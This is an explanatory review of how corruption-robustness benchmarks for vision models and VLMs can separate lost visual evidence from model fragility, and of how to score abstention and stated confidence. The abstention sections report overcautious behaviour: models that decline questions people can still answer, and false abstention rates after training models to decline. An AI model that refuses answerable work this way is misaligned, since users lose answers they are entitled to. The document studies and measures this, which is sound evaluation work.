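A single average score can hide the levels of corruption at which a model does worse than people. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people over the full range of visible corruption. The study tested 14 corruptions with 7,718 participants, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories.

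They measured damage with Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information remains. Their scale, 1 − VIF, runs from 0 for an undamaged image to 1 for one with no visual information left. They then drew a curve of accuracy against damage for people and for each model, and calculated two scores from the areas between the curves:

- the Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) is 1 − (the area by which people lead / the area under the human curve);
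- the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) is the area by which the model leads / the area under the model's curve.

Suppose people score 90 per cent over the milder half of the range and 40 per cent over the rest, while a model scores 80 and 44. On average, the model is 3 points behind. Its HMRI is 1 − 5/65, or 0.92, and its MRSI is 2/62, or 0.03. Reporting both shows that the model does worse than people under mild damage but slightly better under severe damage. The 10-point gap under mild damage is the better evidence of fragility, since people's high scores show that the images still contained the information needed for the task.

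Shen and colleagues found that no model matched people over the whole range, though a few slightly exceeded them at particular levels. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

People also coped about equally well with different types of noise, while the models did not. This offers a simple test for fragility. If two kinds of noise are equally hard for people but a model does much worse with one of them, lost information probably does not explain the difference.

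### Testing only what people can still see

Another way to use human results is to test models only on corruptions mild enough for people to tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* sets two requirements within that range. A model's accuracy should be no lower than on clean images, and its answers should stay as consistent as they are under the slightest changes. Checking consistency requires no labels, so a carmaker could do it with unlabelled recordings.

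The range ends at the first level of damage where people's accuracy falls by a statistically significant amount. For deciding whether a photograph contains a car, that level was 0.98 on the 1 − VIF scale for defocus blur, 0.94 for JPEG compression, 0.91 for Gaussian noise and 0.84 for frost.

ImageNet-C's noise, defocus blur and frost all stay within these limits, but its brightness corruption exceeds the brightness limit. For this simple task, most errors under the first three are therefore probably due to model fragility. None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but some came close. ResNet-50, an older classifier, missed the accuracy requirement by half a point or less on the four corruptions in the published comparison.

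These limits apply only to recognising cars, not finer details such as number plates. The researchers found different limits for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures. They also defined the requirements for detection and segmentation, but ran the experiment only on classification.

Another weakness of using statistical significance to set the limit is that a small experiment can detect only a large fall in human accuracy. The limit will therefore tend to be too high and let in images that people can no longer interpret. A benchmark maker could avoid this by choosing the largest acceptable fall in advance, such as 2 points, and recruiting enough people to measure it.

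A stronger objection to all these methods is that machines may use evidence that people cannot see, such as the faint differences that remain after a severe loss of contrast. Human accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the best possible accuracy. If people do much worse than the image allows, subtracting their drop in accuracy from the model's will attribute to lost information some failures that a better model could have avoided. Limiting viewing time to 200 milliseconds makes this more likely, since people may need longer to find small objects.

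Human results are still a suitable benchmark for some purposes. For example, a driver who could have seen a pedestrian will expect the car's software to detect her too, regardless of the theoretical limit.

### Training a better model

If a better-trained model scores higher on the same corrupted images, the information needed for that score must have survived the corruption. The comparison works best when both models score equally well on clean images, because otherwise the higher-scoring model may just be better at the task.

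Michaelis and colleagues come close to this ideal in their tests on Foggy Cityscapes. They trained one Faster R-CNN detector on ordinary Cityscapes images and another on those images plus copies repainted in the style of artworks. The copies keep the objects in place but change their textures, so the detector has to rely more on shape. Neither detector was trained on foggy images.

| AP on Cityscapes | Ordinary training | With repainted copies added | Ordinary detector's loss | Points recovered |
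|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 36.4 | 36.3 | – | – |
| Fog, β = 0.005 | 30.2 | 32.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Fog, β = 0.01 | 25.1 | 29.9 | 11.3 | 4.8 |
| Fog, β = 0.02 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 7.5 |

In the densest fog tested, the ordinary detector lost 17.7 points and the other detector recovered 7.5 of them, so at least 7.5 points of the loss came from model fragility. The remaining 10.2 points could come from lost information, further fragility or both.

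The recovery is unlikely to come from better guessing, because both detectors learned from the same street layouts. Better guessing might account for a little of it, since repainting could teach a detector to rely more on an object's surroundings.

The same training recovered 7.6 of the 31.9 points lost on PASCAL-C, 5.0 of 24.2 on Cityscapes-C and 2.2 of 18.1 on COCO-C. The small recovery on COCO-C does not show that its images have lost more information, because repainting may be a poor way to correct the model's errors there. The added images also lowered the clean score by 1.7 points.

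A stronger model is less useful for separating lost information from fragility if its clean score is much higher. Hybrid Task Cascade, the best detector in the 2019 tests, scored 32.7 on COCO-C, compared with Faster R-CNN's 18.2. Its clean score was also higher, at 50.6 against 36.3, so it may have found objects that Faster R-CNN misses even in clean images. To allow for this, researchers can compare the detectors object by object. If Faster R-CNN finds a car in the clean photograph but misses it in the corrupted one, and the stronger detector finds it in both, Faster R-CNN's failure is very probably due to fragility.

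#### Training on the bad conditions themselves

Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate copy of the segmentation network DeepLabv3+ on each ACDC condition, using only 400 images per condition. They compared these copies with one trained on the clear street scenes of Cityscapes. The table gives mean IoU.

| Tested on | Trained on Cityscapes | Best copy trained on another ACDC condition | Trained on the same condition |
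|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 65.2 (rain) | 68.7 |
| Night | 25.0 | 46.0 (rain) | 59.2 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 69.3 (snow) | 73.5 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 63.5 (rain) | 70.5 |

Training on foggy images raised the score in fog by 23 points. Some of this gain may be due to camera and location, which also differ between ACDC and Cityscapes. A network trained on Cityscapes might have done worse on Swiss roads even in clear weather.

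The copy trained on rain scored 65.2 on fog, gaining 19.5 of the 23 points without training on any foggy images. Familiarity with the camera and the roads probably explains much of that gain, although training on rain may also help a network handle low contrast.

On night images, the copy trained on rain still scored 13.2 points below the one trained on night images. Both were trained on Swiss roads filmed with the same camera, so most of this gap probably reflects a failure to use evidence in dark images. The researchers mounted the camera outside the windscreen at night and inside it in the rain, which may account for a small part of the gap. Scoring the Cityscapes network on labelled clear images from the same camera and routes would measure the effect of camera and place more directly.

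Results for HRNet, another segmentation network, suggest that lost information explains little of the overall gap between the two datasets. When trained only on Cityscapes, HRNet scored 80.4 per cent there and 35.3 per cent on ACDC, a gap of 45 points. Training on both raised the scores to 81.2 and 74.8 and cut the gap to 6.4 points.

Some of these gains may come from better guesses about ACDC's hidden regions, and scoring only the valid pixels would reduce the effect of guessing. Results for models trained on a corruption should also be left out of the benchmark's ranking, which is meant to test models on corruptions they have never seen.

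#### When most models fail

Most models can get a question wrong even when the corrupted image still shows the answer. Under noise at severity 70, at least 10 of the 14 models failed on 75 of SCEVAL's 273 questions, compared with 17 on clean input. If the audited sample is representative, people would have rejected the gold answer for about 21 of the 273. Even if all 21 were among the 75, that would leave 54 questions that most models failed but whose gold answers people would have accepted.

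### Restoring the image first

A researcher can also try to undo the corruption and run the same model on the result. Restoration cannot add information about the label, so if the score rises, the model had failed to use information that was still in the corrupted image. This is clearest when the restoration is simple arithmetic. If a model fails on a low-contrast photograph but succeeds after software multiplies the differences in brightness by 20, the model was fragile, because the original photograph already contained the evidence it needed.

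Michaelis and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing rain from photographs improved recognition. They also point out that restoration methods usually work for only one type of distortion. A poor result after restoration may therefore mean that the researcher used the wrong method. Restoration can also add artefacts that cause the model to make more errors.

Restorers based on neural networks are harder to interpret because they learn what sharp photographs usually look like and may fill in detail that the corrupted image does not contain. In the bus example, 60 per cent of the blurred digits were 8s and 40 per cent were 3s. A restorer trained to minimise the mean squared error in pixel values will tend to output a blurry mixture of the two, while one trained to make realistic images will output a sharp digit, because a mixture does not look real.

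If the realistic restorer draws an 8 in 60 per cent of cases and a 3 in the rest, regardless of the true digit, and the true digits occur in the same proportions, it will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time. A model that reads the restorer's output will be wrong almost half the time, even if it is very confident. Its score could still rise if it previously guessed at random among ten digits.

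To find out whether a restorer has recovered a detail or invented it, researchers can change the detail before corrupting the image:

1. Make two copies of the clean photograph that differ only in the digit, one with a 3 and one with an 8.
2. Corrupt both with the same settings and the same random noise.
3. Restore both without telling the restorer which is which.
4. Repeat this with many photographs and check how often the restored digit matches the original.

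If the restorer produces the same digit for both copies, it has not recovered the difference. If it usually produces the right digit for each, the corrupted files still contained the evidence. The restorer must not have been trained on the test photographs, since it might then reproduce memorized digits.

### What each method can establish

| Method | What it measures | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
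| Scoring valid items | Loss on items that people can still answer | Audit mistakes, and the assumed clean accuracy and guessing rate if the audit covers only a sample |
| Subtracting the human drop | How much more accuracy models lose than people | Items chosen because people succeeded, or evidence that people cannot see |
| Training a better model | A minimum for fragility | Better guessing, or training data from the same camera and place |
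| Restoring the image | A minimum for fragility in an unchanged model | Invented detail |

Success with a better model or a restored image can prove that useful information remained, but failure does not prove that it was lost. The corruption itself can provide stronger proof of loss, because no model can tell apart two photographs with different labels if the corruption turns them into exactly the same file. The earlier calculations of blur, noise and rounding can identify details for which this is true or nearly true. Unless such a calculation or an audit supports lost information as the cause, any drop in score that better training does not recover should be reported as "unexplained".

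The methods are more informative together. In the 18-point example, the valid share is between 80 and 90 per cent, given the audit's margin of error, so fragility accounts for 7 to 12.5 points of the loss. If another model with the same clean accuracy scores 70 per cent on the corrupted images, at least 8 points must be due to fragility, which narrows the range to 8 to 12.5.

A report for one corruption at one severity could use the template below. The figures continue the same example, and the human scores are invented.

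| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Corruption, setting and image size | Gaussian blur, σ = 3 pixels, 1,024 × 768 |
| Accuracy on all items, clean and corrupted | 80% and 62% |
| Valid items | 85% (170 of 200 audited, margin 5 points) |
| Accuracy on invalid items | 25%, assumed from four options |
| Accuracy on valid items, clean and corrupted | 80% (assumed) and 68.5% |
| People's accuracy on valid items, clean and corrupted | 95% and 93%, from a separate group |
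| Best corrupted score by a model with similar clean accuracy | 70% |
| Score after restoration | Not tested |
| Loss due to fragility | About 10 of 18 points (range 8 to 12.5) |
| Loss due to missing evidence | About 8 of 18 points (range 5.5 to 10) |

Researchers should complete a separate copy for each type of question. They can still publish mPC and rPC alongside these figures for comparison with older work.

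## Scoring a model that says it cannot tell

When a corruption has removed the evidence for an answer, the best response is usually to abstain by saying that the image is not enough to answer the question. Ordinary accuracy gives abstention a score of zero, while a blind guess on a question with four options scores 0.25 on average, so a model can raise its score by guessing whenever it is unsure.

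*Seeing without Looking* (2026) includes an extreme case where VLMs answered 300 yes-or-no questions with the image removed. Several models scored 50 per cent because all their replies counted as "no", the correct answer to half the questions. Another model replied "unknown" to 11 per cent of the questions and scored 47 per cent. The results table marks a lower rate of "unknown" replies as better, even for tests without an image.

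Heavy blur has a similar effect. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three VLMs on questions from twelve benchmarks, blurring the images in seven steps. Many answers stayed the same at every step, even after object outlines had disappeared, and these unchanged answers still scored well.

### Separate credit for answers and abstentions

An audit by people shows which items call for abstention. The model should answer when people can still give the gold answer and abstain when they reply "cannot tell". Items that people confidently get wrong, as with the merged cups, are best left out of the score, since it would be unfair to expect a model to notice a problem that people miss.

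VizWiz already accepts "unanswerable" as an answer, KIE-HVQA expects blanks for hidden letters, and uncertainty-aware IoU gives credit for withholding labels on hidden pixels. A rule for corrupted questions could work as follows:

- On a valid item, a correct answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points.
- On an item that people cannot answer, abstention earns 1 point and any answer loses k points, even if it matches the gold answer.

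The score is the total divided by the number of items. The table applies the rule to three hypothetical models on 170 valid items and 30 that people could not answer.

| | Always answers | Abstains too readily | Abstains selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid items: correct | 119 | 95 | 115 |
| Valid items: wrong | 51 | 15 | 38 |
| Valid items: abstained | 0 | 60 | 17 |
| Other items: abstained | 0 | 27 | 24 |
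| Other items: answered (matching gold) | 30 (8) | 3 (1) | 6 (2) |
| Ordinary accuracy | 63.5% | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Score with k = 0 | 59.5% | 61.0% | 69.5% |
| Score with k = 0.5 | 39.3% | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Score with k = 1 | 19.0% | 52.0% | 47.5% |

Ordinary accuracy gives first place to the model that always answers. When k, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 0, the selective model leads by 8.5 points. The overcautious model barely beats the one that always answers, because the overcautious model declined 60 questions that people could answer. It comes first once k exceeds about 0.65, because it gives only 18 penalised answers, compared with 44 from the selective model.

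The penalty k for a wrong answer should reflect how much harm an error would do in use. On a valid item, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above k / (1 + k), which is 50 per cent for k = 1 and 90 per cent for k = 9. A high penalty would suit a program that reads medicine labels, and a low one a search through holiday photographs. Benchmark makers should choose k before they see any results.

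Evaluators should also publish the separate rates, because a total score can hide which type of error a model makes. The overcautious model abstained on 35 per cent of valid items and the selective one on 10 per cent. Averaging accuracy on valid items with the abstention rate on the others would be a poor substitute for the scoring rule, because a model that always abstained would score 50 per cent and the model that always answers would score 35. Only 15 per cent of the items call for abstention.

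Before penalising answers to the 30 items, the benchmark maker should check how many match the gold answer. The model that always answers matched 8, about as many as guessing would produce. If it had matched 20, the images or the wording of the questions would probably still contain evidence that people had missed, and the items should not require abstention.

### Requests for a clearer chart

Models sometimes ask for a better image, but how often they do depends heavily on the corruption. In *Losing the Plot*, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) showed three VLMs 100 charts, each with five statements, and asked them to find the one that contradicted the chart. They applied ten ImageNet-C corruptions at severities 2 and 4 and counted replies that asked for clarification or flagged poor image quality. The table gives correct answers out of 100 at severity 4, with the number of such replies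 in brackets.

| Corruption | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| Defocus blur | 54 (20) | 51 (9) | 50 (11) |
| Gaussian blur | 45 (16) | 54 (11) | 54 (11) |
| Motion blur | 49 (6) | 45 (25) | 77 (0) |
| Contrast | 63 (0) | 57 (1) | 57 (1) |
| Gaussian noise | 59 (0) | 68 (0) | 67 (0) |
| Impulse noise | 59 (0) | 67 (2) | 67 (2) |
| Pixelation | 55 (0) | 72 (0) | 79 (0) |
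| JPEG compression | 61 (0) | 75 (0) | 85 (0) |

The models flagged a problem in 12 per cent of replies under the three blurs and 0.3 per cent under the other seven corruptions. These figures are approximate because Claude and Gemini have identical entries in three rows, which may be a copying mistake.

Shin and colleagues say that under the other corruptions, models often answered even when people could not read the chart. They report no test of whether people could read the charts, so their figures do not show how many of these answers should have been abstentions. Under JPEG compression, Claude scored only one point below its clean result, so most of those charts were evidently still readable and it was right to answer. Missed abstentions are more likely under the contrast corruption, where Gemini lost 31 points and flagged only one chart.

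Accuracy alone also does not show how GPT-4o's responses changed as defocus blur increased. At severity 2, it gave 53 correct answers and flagged 6 charts, which leaves 41 wrong answers if none of the flagged replies was also correct. At severity 4, it gave 54 correct answers and flagged 20 charts, which leaves 26 wrong answers on the same assumption.

The researchers suggest screening charts with ARNIQA, an automatic measure of image quality, before giving them to a model, but in their own results the scores did not reliably track Claude's accuracy. Pixelated charts had the lowest ARNIQA scores, yet Claude answered 72 of them correctly. Charts with motion blur scored slightly better than those with Gaussian noise, but Claude answered 45 of them correctly, compared with 68 of the noisy ones. A filter based on these scores would reject many usable charts and let through many that the model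 could not read.

### Stated confidence

Asking a model how sure it is gives more detail than a choice between answering and abstaining. In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked three VLMs, all now old (GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus), to add a confidence between 0 and 100 per cent to each answer. They used 36 easy questions from VQA and 29 deliberately difficult ones, and corrupted the images with Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression at five severities.

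They measured the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and calculates

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

If a model states 90 per cent confidence for every answer and gets 60 per cent right, its ECE is 30 points. On the difficult questions, ECE rose with severity for all three models and all three corruptions, because accuracy fell and confidence mostly stayed high. On the easy questions, ECE rose only slightly for blur and compression.

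For one question, about what was on a sheep, the correct answer was an ear tag, which GPT-4V found in the clean image. At noise severity 3 it was 100 per cent confident that there was nothing unusual, and at severity 4 it was 90 per cent confident that the sheep wore a blue blanket. At severity 5 it replied for the first time that it could not make out the details. This study, like the chart study, found that models recognised heavy blur more readily than noise. The models sometimes mistook noisy photographs for paintings made of dots.

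Borszukovszki and colleagues excluded refusals from the accuracy and ECE figures. This avoids penalising abstention, but it can make a model that refuses often look better than it is. If a model answers 18 of 36 questions correctly and then refuses 12 of the 18 it had got wrong, its accuracy rises from 50 to 75 per cent with no more correct answers. Scores calculated this way should be reported with the share of questions answered.

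The study also included 13 counting questions, for which the models had to give a 95 per cent confidence range for the true number. In most tests, fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it. The models' best estimates were often reasonably close, so the ranges failed mainly because they were too narrow.

One counting question was impossible to answer even from the clean photograph. It asked for the number of bamboo trees, but the picture showed only branches and no trunks, so nobody could tell which branches belonged to the same tree. Each model received this question 16 times, once with the clean image and 15 times with corrupted versions. Across all 208 counting queries, GPT-4V refused 9 times, Gemini twice and Claude never. Even if all those refusals were on the bamboo question, GPT-4V gave a range for it at least 7 times, Gemini at least 14 times and Claude all 16 times. Questions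 like this are useful in a benchmark of corrupted images because they test abstention separately from the ability to notice poor image quality.

### Comparing models' abstention with people's

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) compares how often models and people abstain as evidence disappears. It tests ten models that take video, sound and text. Each of the 255 questions is about something present in all three channels, such as a barking dog, and has five options, one of which is to abstain. "Corruption" here means replacing one or more channels with material about something else, so the results do not transfer directly to blur or noise.

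Their abstention calibration error is the average gap between the model's abstention rate and the human rate with 0, 1, 2 and 3 channels replaced:

ACE = ¼ × sum of |model's rate − human rate|.

The table shows rates for the artificially generated videos and sounds, with errors recalculated from the published rates. The last row is for a hypothetical model that never abstains.

| Abstention rate (%) | None replaced | One | Two | Three | ACE |
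|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 97.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 43.8 | 81.4 | 21 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 | 22 |
| Phi-4 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 24 |
| Never abstains | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25 |

Gemini 2.0 and VideoLLaMA2 have nearly the same error for opposite reasons. Gemini 2.0 declined many questions that people could answer, while VideoLLaMA2 answered most of the questions that people could not. ACE compares only rates, so a model could match the human rate exactly while abstaining on the wrong items.

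People abstained surprisingly rarely when two channels were replaced. If the video shows a dog, the sound is a bell and the text describes a guitar, abstaining seems reasonable. People probably chose the guitar because the question and options fitted only that. Some of the models' abstentions at this level may therefore be sensible caution.

A benchmark of blurred images could make the same comparison at each severity, using the "cannot tell" replies people gave in its audit. The human rate would be too low a target for counting questions, because people often don't notice that objects have merged.

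### How the prompt changes the result

A model may abstain only if the prompt allows it. *HumaniBench* (Raza, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on news photographs with added blur, noise, compression or covered patches. The prompt tells the model to reply "Uncertain" if the change to the image "obscures critical evidence". This wording is better than an instruction to abstain on poor images because it directs the model to the evidence needed to answer the question.

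However, Raza and colleagues count "Uncertain" as incorrect when they measure accuracy, reasoning that the task requires an answer, though they exempt such replies from their separate penalties for bias and harmful content. Their robustness score works like rPC, so it penalises models that follow the instruction. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on clean images, and blur then hides the evidence for 20 questions, 16 of which the model had answered correctly. If it replies "Uncertain" to those 20, it keeps 64 correct answers, or 80 per cent of its clean score. If it instead guesses between two possible answers, it gets about 10 of the 20 right, for a total of about 74, or 92.5 per cent of its clean score.

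In the published results, LLaVA-v1.6 kept 78 per cent of its clean accuracy and GPT-4o kept 62 per cent. These figures alone do not show whether GPT-4o read the altered images less well or replied "Uncertain" more often.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning can also change how often a model abstains. In the tests by Al Nazi and colleagues, it lowered Gemini 2.0's abstention rate from 44 to 24 per cent with two channels replaced, which was closer to the human rate. With all three replaced, people almost always abstained, but the model's rate fell from 81 to 51 per cent. ACE improved slightly, from 21 to 20, even though the model now answered about half of the questions that people could not.

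Researchers can measure the effect of the prompt by running each image twice, once with permission to abstain and once without. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) describes this design for medical VLMs, with noise or blur increasing until the image is black. It sorts replies into gold answers, other answers and abstentions. It cautions that removing the option to abstain also changes the rest of the prompt, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) compares two wordings of the option to abstain in fog, which helps show whether a result depends on one phrase.

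Training a model to decline can also make it decline questions it should answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports false abstention rates from 3.5 to 25 per cent, depending on the set-up. Any test of a prompt or training method should therefore include both clean images and corrupted images that people can still read.

### Best guesses with a confidence

A forced guess is sometimes more useful than an abstention. If a dark shape on the road has a 30 per cent chance of being a pedestrian, a car should slow down, and "I cannot tell" gives its software little to act on. Forced answers can also reveal unnecessary caution. If a model declines 60 four-option questions but gets 40 right when forced to choose, it had more evidence than its abstentions suggested.

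A model can give its best guess and still report its uncertainty by adding a confidence. The Brier score rewards accurate confidence. It is the average of

(confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. If a model guesses among four options on unreadable images, it scores 0.19 when it states 25 per cent confidence and 0.61 when it states 90 per cent. On average, it cannot improve its score by stating more or less confidence than its true chance of being right. The Brier score also works without an audit of each item, because a model that recognises lost evidence should lower its confidence as its accuracy falls.

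The person using the answer can then choose a confidence threshold that suits the task. However, confidence does not explain why an answer is doubtful. *HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly places a traffic cone to the left of a car. The model may have seen the cone poorly, relied on the wording of the question, or recognised both objects but confused left with right. Its confidence could be the same in all three cases. A benchmark can also ask the model what evidence is missing, so that a model shown the blurred kitchen might reply "coffee, 30 per cent, label unreadable". The evaluator could then check that reason against the legibility labels from the audit.
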